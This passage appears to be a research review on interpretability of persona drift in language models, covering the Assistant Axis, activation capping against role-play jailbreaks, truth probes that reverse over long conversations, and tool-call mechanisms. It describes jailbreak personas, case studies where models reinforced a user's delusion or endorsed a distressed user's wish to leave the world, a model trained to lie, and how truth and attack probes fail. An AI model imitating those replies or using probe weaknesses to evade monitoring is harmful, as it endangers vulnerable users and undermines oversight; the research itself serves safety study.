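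Li and colleagues suspect that fading attention to the system prompt causes the drift. In one head of LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. This is only a correlation, and the drift was measured in a larger model. Boosting attention to the system prompt reduced the drift, but it might have done so even if fading attention was not the cause.

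An assigned character can also fade back into the default one. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, and models told to be cold became warmer.

### A persona as a direction

To find a persona in the activations, researchers compare answers in character with ordinary ones. If a model answers the same question once as a pirate and once as itself, both answers have the same subject, so much of the difference in their average activations should come from the character. Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to any one of them:

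$$v_{\text{persona}} = \bar{h}_{\text{in character}} - \bar{h}_{\text{default}}.$$

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to single traits, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used the vectors to monitor and steer traits, and to detect changes in character after further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that in the model Apertus, the vectors for four traits were already distinct after 1.4% of the initial training.

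In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main way in which whole characters differ. They studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. Another model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in character. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the answer tokens, separately for fully and partly in-character answers, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

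They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it were similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the nearer end of this component, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

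This led to a simpler definition. The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the mean of the vectors for the $R$ roles that the model played fully:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r.$$

The difference vector points in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference because the first component doesn't always clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not.

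Projecting a reply's average activation onto $a$ gives its position on the axis, a single number that is higher when the model is closer to its default persona. This number leaves out much of the variation in activations, since even all the persona components together account for only 19 to 34% of the variance on real chat replies.

Steering shows that the axis affects behaviour. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen. But when Lu and colleagues also steered it away from the Assistant end of the axis, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the prompt.

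Playing a role doesn't seem to replace the Assistant persona completely. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the default persona of Gemma 3 4B with four roles, including a janitor and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five personas. The roles kept many of the Assistant's features and added others for tone, subject and what the paper calls "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model writes as the character instead of describing it.

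### Following the axis from reply to reply

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They wrote five user profiles for each kind and generated 20 topics per profile. Each conversation ran for up to 15 exchanges, and the models under test had no system prompt. For each exchange, they averaged the activations of the tested model's reply and projected the average onto the axis.

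In coding conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant end throughout. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved all three models well away from it, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the user asked for a particular literary voice, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the user's latest message predicts the position of the model's next reply. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and fitted a regression on these vectors. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. Replies were farther from that end after emotional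 disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests for a specific authorial voice.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. If so, "drift" is a slightly misleading word, because the model may only be responding to increasingly personal or philosophical messages, with no shift building up in the model itself. The regression can't show whether this is the case, because the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation. A better test would put the same message into conversations with different histories, as Li and colleagues did with their test questions.

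A small pilot by Danilov and colleagues suggests that conversation history can affect a model's persona. A model playing the user kept the same emotional tone for ten turns. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature for immersive simulation was inactive in the first reply and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth. In Gemma 3 4B, a similar feature was strongly active from the start. In both models, the features were almost inactive in neutral conversations. The pilot included only 12 emotional conversations. The researchers chose the opening prompts because they activated the feature in Gemma, so the gradual rise in Llama is the more informative result.

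### Distance from the Assistant and harmful replies

A model can be far from its default persona without being dangerous. Lu and colleagues measured how the two are related, using conversations of only two exchanges. In the first, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as one about ransomware attacks. They combined 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests.

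The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model later gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers between openings. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but the role also mattered. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

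These distances came from role prompts, so the correlation may not hold for a model that moves as far over 15 exchanges of ordinary conversation. The evidence on longer conversations consists of a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. The user's family was worried, and Qwen, which had hedged at first, later assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The projection fell over both conversations.

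The movement can also reverse. A jailbreak prompt made Qwen play a broker of illegal stock tips, a persona far from the Assistant end. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection and changes an activation only when it falls below this value:

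$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the minimum projection. If $\tau$ is 10 and an activation has a projection of 7, the formula adds 3 units of $v$ to bring the projection up to 10. An activation with a projection of 12 is unchanged. Ordinary steering would add the same amount of $v$ to both activations.

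Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 (they did not test Gemma). They used 1,100 prompts with instructions to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, such prompts succeed 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, although Anthropic reports roughly 50% in its summary of the work. With a 60% reduction, about a quarter to a third of the attempts would still succeed.

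Performance barely dropped on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same benchmarks and jailbreaks, so the results for both capability and jailbreaks are probably somewhat optimistic.

Capping also affects ordinary activations. The best value of $\tau$ was close to the average for default Assistant replies, so many ordinary activations should fall below it. Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched, but four benchmarks could easily miss side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured many behaviours at once and found that 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested were linked, so that steering one also changed the other. Its results are for ordinary steering,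 and capping may do less damage, but a mathematics score doesn't show whether a capped model writes fiction as well as before.

In the long case studies, Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on. Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognised the signs of distress. Capping affected the final replies directly, by changing the activations at the last turn, and indirectly, because the context by then contained the model's earlier, more careful replies.

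### When the other speaker is a model

A simulated user is also a language model, and its habits could affect the results. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a vector with a separate text-embedding network, so their results concern the text rather than the debaters' activations.

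When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in a shared region and ended in one typical of the model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, meaning states into which a system tends to settle. The regions also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds. An earlier example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

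"Attractor" is a strong word for this evidence. To show that a state attracts, one would want to disturb a conversation and see whether it returns, and Ko and Geiping did not do this. They did pair different models and measure how far each moved towards the other's usual endpoint. If $s_A$ is the embedding of model A's last message in a debate with itself, and $m_{A|B}$ that of its last message in a debate with B, the pull is

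$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's endpoint, and 1 means it moved the full distance. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, so some models are much easier to move than others. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. The endpoints also shifted a long way in directions unrelated to the partner.

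The models playing the user could therefore have caused some of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured. Three different models played this role, so one model's quirks are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, and people checked the transcripts for naturalness. But the instructions gave the simulated user's purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior", which is not what an ordinary person who is upset is trying to do. Simulated users can also lose their assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which deals with conversations between simulated speakers, cites several studies in which instructions lost their effect as a conversation grew longer. Lu and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that drift can happen without a deliberate jailbreak, but weak evidence of how often it happens with real users.

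### Do coding conversations really stay stable?

Many agents write code, but the coding conversations that Lu and colleagues found to be stable were short chats without tools. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, including one with 9,643 agent steps. At various points they copied the text so far, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and discarded the copy after the answer. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant style.

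A typical answer was that the model has no preferences after the filler, but Python after the coding session. In the 9,643-step session, scores for 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.3 points between the two conditions. Newer models were not consistently more stable. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6.

This change differs in kind from the one in the therapy conversations. For most of the models that Ding and colleagues examined closely, it appeared within the first few dozen steps and did not grow over thousands more. Text from an unrelated coding session had about the same effect, as did the original session in shuffled order. Summarising old text to save space did not reset the scores. These results suggest that the models respond to the kind of text in their context, not to a long history. The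 size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but some other judges' scores showed a gap in the opposite direction.

Stating a favourite language poses little safety risk, but some models also broke simple format rules more often after a coding session. The result suggests that the bug-fixing agent's style would change early in the run and then stay much the same. It provides little evidence about whether the agent would still be trying to repair the invoice code at step 120, because a model can sound exactly like an assistant while pursuing the wrong goal.

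### What moves a model along the axis

Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis after a coding session had lowered its projection. The projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points, so a normal projection doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. This doesn't refute the earlier results, because they steered at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had needed several for capping.

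Steering and capping along the axis change what models do, so it is still more than a probe. A developer could also use it as an alarm by computing the projection after every reply, which takes little compute, provided that the direction keeps its meaning late in a conversation. But the axis doesn't explain the drift mechanistically. Lu and colleagues know which kinds of message come before a low projection, but not which attention heads attend to those messages, what the heads add to the residual stream, or how later layers turn the result into a different character.

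Fading attention to the system prompt can't explain the shift, at least in their conversations, because the tested models had no system prompt. *Steering at the Source* (2026) shows that in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, persona vectors change sharply at particular layers, and that these changes are not just a side effect of how activations change in general. This finding narrows down where in the network to look, but does not identify which part of a conversation causes the shift.

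A turn-level attribution graph could address that question. Its edges would estimate how much each earlier turn raised or lowered the projection of a late reply onto the axis. A researcher could then remove a turn that the graph marks as important, or replace it with a neutral one of the same length, and check whether the projection changes as predicted.

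## Whether findings from short prompts hold later in a conversation

A direction such as the Assistant Axis can only work as an alarm if it represents the same thing late in a conversation as in the short exchanges researchers used to find it. Two studies from 2026 test similar assumptions. One tracks a direction for factual truth through whole conversations, and the other measures which layers matter as an agent's run gets longer.

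### A direction for true answers

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. The researchers collected yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using the activation at the answer token. Because they supplied both answers, they could also measure how the model represents an answer it would never give.

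They then asked questions at different points in a conversation and calculated a margin between the true and false answers:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left( \phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-) \right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's raw score, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later swap, it subtracts 3. A negative total means that the probe now ranks false answers above true ones. (In this study, a user message and the reply to it count as one turn, and turn 0 is an empty context.)

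A probe trained this way may have learned something other than truth, because the true answer is usually also the one the assistant is about to give. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and then added two examples of reversed answers, including one in which the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples, so the probe had apparently learned which answer suited the situation. A direction for ethical answers also flipped.

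For the main experiments, they therefore trained a new probe on questions asked in both an empty context and the opposite-day context, and labelled each answer by whether it was actually true. A probe that follows the expected answer would fail on the opposite-day questions, so this training favours a direction that tracks truth in both settings.

### Conversations that reverse the margin

In the main tests, Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripted conversations with a model as if Gemma had written the model's replies. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

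The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative in both cases. After the consciousness script, for example, the claim that the model has subjective experiences moved to the side of true answers. The accuracy of Gemma's answers fell only from 99% to 95% on general facts, but from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions. The consciousness figures assume that the model has no subjective experiences, which is harder to verify than a claim about chakras.

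The margin also reversed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying it, keeping the user's messages as close to the script as possible. When Gemma's context included a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the margin for questions about that subject hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved the margin somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

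The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker form of the reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest model may simply be worse at using a long context. There is little evidence from other model families. Qwen3 14B showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, so the longer test had no reliable baseline.

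Steering also became less predictable. To test it, Lampinen and colleagues found a separate direction at the token before the answer. Adding this vector in an empty context made "Yes" more likely. Adding it after the chakras conversation made "Yes" less likely on the chakra questions, though it still worked as expected after the consciousness conversation. Developers therefore can't assume that a steering vector that works in one long conversation will work in another. The experiment doesn't show that the original factuality direction influences answers, because that direction comes from a different token position.

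### Belief, role or a mislabelled probe

The reversal has at least three possible explanations. The model may have come to represent the false claims as true, which would be close to a change of belief. It may be playing a role and representing what that role would assert. Or the probe may have been measuring something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, and their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the script, the margin moved back and forth each time the speaker changed, which is hard to explain as a change of belief. The weak effect of stories also fits role-play, since a story doesn't require the model to speak as the character. The replay result is less informative, because reading someone else's words could also change a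 model's beliefs.

One result is harder to explain as role-play. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved back towards the true answers but did not become positive. If the margin depended only on the model's current role, it should have recovered fully when the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin for general facts also shrank after this exchange, which the researchers had not expected.

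To test for a change of belief, researchers can check whether the model relies on the claim outside the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B assert something false, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. Versions trained to speak as historical characters defended their characters' false beliefs only 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35%. A version with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82%.

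A truth probe separated these cases too. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, character training raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, while emergent misalignment raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities and similar subjects by 0.28. Asking the same follow-up questions after the chakras conversation would help show whether Gemma had changed its view of chakras or only the way it spoke.

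### Could the probe have measured something else?

Some published truth probes fail even without a long conversation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models that were playing characters set by a short system prompt, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one test, the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. One probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

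Many of the probes seemed to measure whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the model had to answer in square brackets. When the correct answer lacked brackets and a wrong one had them, nearly all the probes ranked the wrong answer higher. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions that the model had to answer falsely, a remedy much like the opposite-day control. The new probe scored 0.976 on Llama in the test with shared character prompts.

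Von Klinski and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the conversation study, and the new probe stayed at 0.90 or above. This is evidence against the idea that a role erases the difference between true and false, at least when the role comes from a one-line prompt. It is unclear why the opposite-day probe reversed in the same model. The conversations may have had a stronger effect than a short prompt. The probes also differ, since the new one reads the token that ends the reply and was trained on a wider mix of sentences. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would be an obvious next experiment, but they leave longer conversations to future work.

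In a simpler setting, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's predictions can reverse while the truth remains readable from the model's activations. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a probe trained only on these trials can't learn to tell them apart. On rival trials, they are opposites. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to rivals, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

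The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the bit appeared in the prompt, so the probe may only have detected a stored copy of it. Even so, a below-chance score alone can't show that a model no longer encodes the truth. Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each prompt can create apparent changes. On one prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a retrained probe scored 0.080 and a fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. The conversation study avoids this problem because it used a fixed direction for all turns.

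Truth directions also vary across short, isolated sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, with false ones above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context can shift a sentence's position along a truth direction.

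On balance, role-play is the best account of the reversal, but the probe may track what the current speaker would endorse rather than what is true. Such a probe would agree with truth on ordinary questions and reverse during role-play. Opposite day doesn't fully rule this out, because a model that gives reversed answers as a game isn't speaking as someone who believes them. A stronger test would be to train a probe on true and false answers from many conversations with different roles, then apply it to a conversation on a new topic. If it still ranked true answers higher, the reversal would be a fault in the original probe. If no such probe worked, the case for a deeper change in the model would be stronger, especially if the model also defended the false claims outside the role.

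### Layer use as an agent's run gets longer

Short-prompt studies have also suggested that some layers matter much less than others for later text. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the prediction at the current token but had little effect on later tokens. The second half seemed mostly to refine the next-token probabilities. If this held for agents, a researcher tracing how an early error message affects a late command could largely ignore the second half of the layers at the message's tokens.

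The models did not seem to use more layers for harder problems either. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found the same in Qwen2.5 models, including versions trained for long reasoning. But the short-prompt evidence is mixed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models finish easier parts of a task in early layers and harder parts in later ones.

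Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, repeated such tests on agent trajectories from three domains: research across many documents, code generation and questions about tables. To measure how much layer $l$ depends on an earlier layer $s$ at turn $r$, they calculated

$$E^{(r)}(s,l) = \max_p \frac{\lVert C_l^{(r)} - \tilde{C}_l^{(r)} \rVert}{\lVert C_l^{(r)} \rVert}.$$

$C_l^{(r)}$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream, and $\tilde{C}_l^{(r)}$ is what it adds when the model skips layer $s$ from position $p$ onwards. If the normal contribution has length 10 and skipping changes it by a vector of length 2, the effect is 0.2. A second test skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured how the predictions after that position changed.

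In the first turn of a coding run, the middle and deep layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking had little influence on later predictions, much as with single prompts. By the fourth turn, layers 10 to 45 out of 48 had much more influence, and more pairs of layers depended on each other. Cui and Luo saw the same shift in two separate sets of trajectories from the three domains. Because another model, MiniMax-M2, had written the trajectories, they also ran the test on MiniMax-M2 itself. The results were similar, so the shift doesn't depend on whether a model processes its own text.

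A third test measured whether each layer's contribution reinforces the existing residual stream by pointing in the same direction or partly cancels it by pointing in the opposite direction. The contributions switched between the two more often in the fifth turn than in the first. Cui and Luo interpret this as repeated correction of the agent's internal state.

Text length may explain part of these results. The formula takes the largest effect at any position, so a later turn can score higher just because its text is longer. The researchers attribute the shift to the task becoming more complex, but comparing different trajectories and models doesn't separate complexity from length. Running the same test on ordinary text as long as the fourth turn, or on a shuffled version of the trajectory, would be a better control.

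The study's measures of effective depth, the layer by which a certain kind of processing is largely complete, don't settle the question. The first measure is the layer where contributions finally switch from cancelling the residual stream to reinforcing it. The other two are based on a next-token prediction taken from each layer. One is the layer where this prediction's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the five most likely tokens in each of the two predictions overlap by more than 30%. The table gives each depth as a share of all layers, with the range across three tasks or domains.

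| Model and setting | Reinforcing begins | Distance halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, single prompts | 0.69–0.73 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct, agent runs | 0.40–0.42 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, agent runs | 0.40–0.42 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94–0.98 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, agent runs | 0.28–0.74 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.78–0.89 |
| MiniMax-M2, agent runs | 0.26–0.47 | 0.89–0.94 | 1.00 |

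The single-prompt figures come from Hu and colleagues, and the agent figures come from Cui and Luo. Together, the figures don't show that agents generally use more depth. The two Qwen generations have nearly the same values on the last two measures, and on the first, the agent runs reach the threshold earlier. The comparison is rough because the models differ in architecture, and Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable. More importantly, Cui and Luo report effective depth by domain instead of by turn, so only the layer-skipping tests directly address the claim that later turns use deeper layers.

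### Which findings carried over

The probe's direction for general facts still worked at the end of both conversations, but its direction for the topic under discussion did not. This result depends on how researchers find the direction. Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for consistent yes/no answers without labels, often scored below chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

Length alone does not seem to be the main problem. Kramár and colleagues trained several cyberattack probes without any long prompts. One that used the highest score in short windows of text missed 9% of attacks in short prompts, but only 3% in prompts of up to about a million tokens, where a complete request was hidden in code. A change in what the activations mean therefore can't explain why averaging probes fail on long prompts. The short-window probe did worse on attacks that developed gradually over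 several turns, missing 26% of them even though its training data included such conversations.

Steering also carried over in some settings. *VERS* (2026) reports that a vector for reducing expressions of doubt worked as well at the 50th paragraph of a long answer as at the start. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), researchers tuned each method on a single exchange and then tested it over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept fell from 93% to 80% for the paper's own method, from 91% to 71% for a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% for a standard steering vector, which made the model repeat itself. A standard vector can therefore fail because its effects build up in the stored activations, even if the vector still represents the same concept.

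The claim that deep layers matter little for later text held in the first turn of an agent's run but apparently not in the fourth. So when a researcher traces an early error message to a late command, short-prompt studies don't justify leaving out the deep layers at that message. Similar questions apply to a vector that controls tool calls, which may not transfer to new settings, and to a web-agent probe that is sensitive to prompt format.

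If the bug-fixing agent's activations behave like Gemma's, a truth probe trained on short prompts would still work at step 120 for a statement about geography. It would be least reliable for the claim that the test is wrong, because the agent's earlier reasoning contains arguments for that claim.

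## How a model decides to call a tool

Even if the bug-fixing agent wrongly concludes that the test is at fault, the shop's code doesn't change until the agent calls a tool. The choice between calling a tool and answering in text is one of the few agent decisions whose mechanism researchers have begun to trace. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a vector that controls this choice in seven open-weight models and partly explains how one of them, Qwen3-8B, computes it.

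### One verb in a long prompt

Matched prompts for patching are hard to build for agents, but Gong and colleagues found that in coding tasks, changing one verb can be enough to create a matched pair. They gave Qwen3-8B a file-writing tool and requests such as "Save the function body in solve.py", followed by a description of the function. The model called the tool when the request used an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) and answered in text when it used an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study).

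When Qwen3-8B calls a tool, its output starts with a special token, the call marker. With written reasoning switched off, the first generated token therefore shows whether the model is calling a tool. Researchers can score this decision with one forward pass, as they can the choice between "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small.

Gong and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts in which changing the verb changed the model's decision. They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and another 200 to test it. The results therefore cover only cases where the verb is decisive, and don't measure how common those cases are.

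### The tool-call vector

To find where the model holds the decision, researchers copied the residual stream at one layer and position from the execution run into the analysis run. In early layers, copying the state at the verb's position changed the decision. In later layers, copying it at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first output token, changed the decision. At layer 24 of 36, copying the state there produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

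The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two states at this position:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{exec}} - h_i^{\text{an}}\right).$$

Adding it to the state on an analysis prompt should produce a call, and subtracting it on an execution prompt should prevent one. To measure both effects, Gong and colleagues used the call marker's mean logit (raw score), $z$:

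$$\mathrm{Suff} = \frac{z_{\text{an}+\mu} - z_{\text{an}}}{z_{\text{exec}} - z_{\text{an}}}, \qquad \mathrm{Necc} = \frac{z_{\text{exec}} - z_{\text{exec}-\mu}}{z_{\text{exec}} - z_{\text{an}}}.$$

The marker's logit averaged 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector to the analysis prompts raised the logit by 7.39, which gives a sufficiency of 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03. Subtracting the vector from the execution prompts lowered the logit by 7.48, which gives a necessity of 7.48 / 7.17 = 1.04. Both interventions flipped the decision on all held-out prompts.

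The name "necessity" overstates what the second measure shows. Subtracting a fixed vector pushes the state in the opposite direction, so the test shows that this push prevents calls, not that the model needs the direction to call a tool. Part of the effect of adding the vector could also come from disturbing the state. In a separate test at layer 24, adding a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, compared with 100% for the tool-call vector.

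### A tendency to call, and its suppression

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold, not a verb like "write", makes the model likely to call a tool, and that verbs like "discuss" suppress this tendency. To test the scaffold's role, they removed parts of it and measured the average probability of the call marker. They used the analysis verbs and a set of neutral ones, such as "handle" and "process".

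| Parts of the scaffold in the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format rules | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role instructions, neutral text as long as the tool description, format rules | 73% | 16% |
| Role instructions, format rules | 95% | 41% |
| Format rules only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Role instructions, tool description | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With the format rules alone, the model almost always starts a call, even when the user only asks it to discuss the code. Adding the tool description makes the model more sensitive to the request, although neutral text of the same length has some of the same effect. The last row is harder to interpret because the format rules tell the model to use the call marker. Without them, it might still try to call the tool in another format, which this measure would miss.

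The tendency also depends on having a task. With the full scaffold, greetings and unrelated questions never led to a call, and a coding task without any verb led to one in 32% of cases. The effect of a verb depends on the available tool. When the tool wrote files, "write" led to a call in every case and "review" in only 4%. When the tool submitted reviews, "review" led to a call in every case and "write" in 34%. The model apparently responds to how well the request fits the tool.

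To see how the request changes the decision, Gong and colleagues measured what each component adds along the tool-call vector. Most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt appears in layers 20 to 23, where the MLPs contribute 78% of it and attention heads the rest. They then used transcoders to split the MLP outputs into features. If a feature has average activations $\bar{a}_f$ on the two kinds of prompt and writes in direction $w_f$, its contribution to the difference is

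$$\kappa_f = \left(\bar{a}_f^{\text{exec}} - \bar{a}_f^{\text{an}}\right)\left(w_f \cdot \hat{\mu}_\Delta\right),$$

where $\hat{\mu}_\Delta$ is the tool-call vector scaled to length one. A feature can make this difference larger without ever promoting a call. Suppose its activation is 1 on execution prompts and 5 on analysis prompts, and it pushes against the vector with strength −0.5. Its contribution is then (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = 2, which comes entirely from holding back calls on analysis prompts.

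Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much in total as features more active on execution prompts. One of them, in layer 23, is associated with words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing". When Gong and colleagues switched off five of the strongest suppressing features, the rate of tool calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random suppressing features from the same layers had no such effect. The five features account for only 9% of the distance between the two states, so many others must contribute.

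Another experiment gives stronger evidence that calling is the default. The researchers exchanged the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 between the two prompts in each pair, which moved each state about three quarters of the way towards the other along the tool-call vector. Analysis prompts then led to calls in 95% of cases, but execution prompts still did so in 93%. Only states close to the analysis end seem to prevent a call. When the researchers restored the original position along the vector and left everything else exchanged, analysis prompts went back to 0% calls and execution prompts to 100%. This is better evidence than subtraction that the model's own decision depends on this direction.

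After layer 24, three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format rules on execution prompts than on analysis prompts, and they raise the score of the call marker. Adding the vector to the model's activations on an analysis prompt increases the heads' contribution almost to its level on execution prompts, even though the text is the same.

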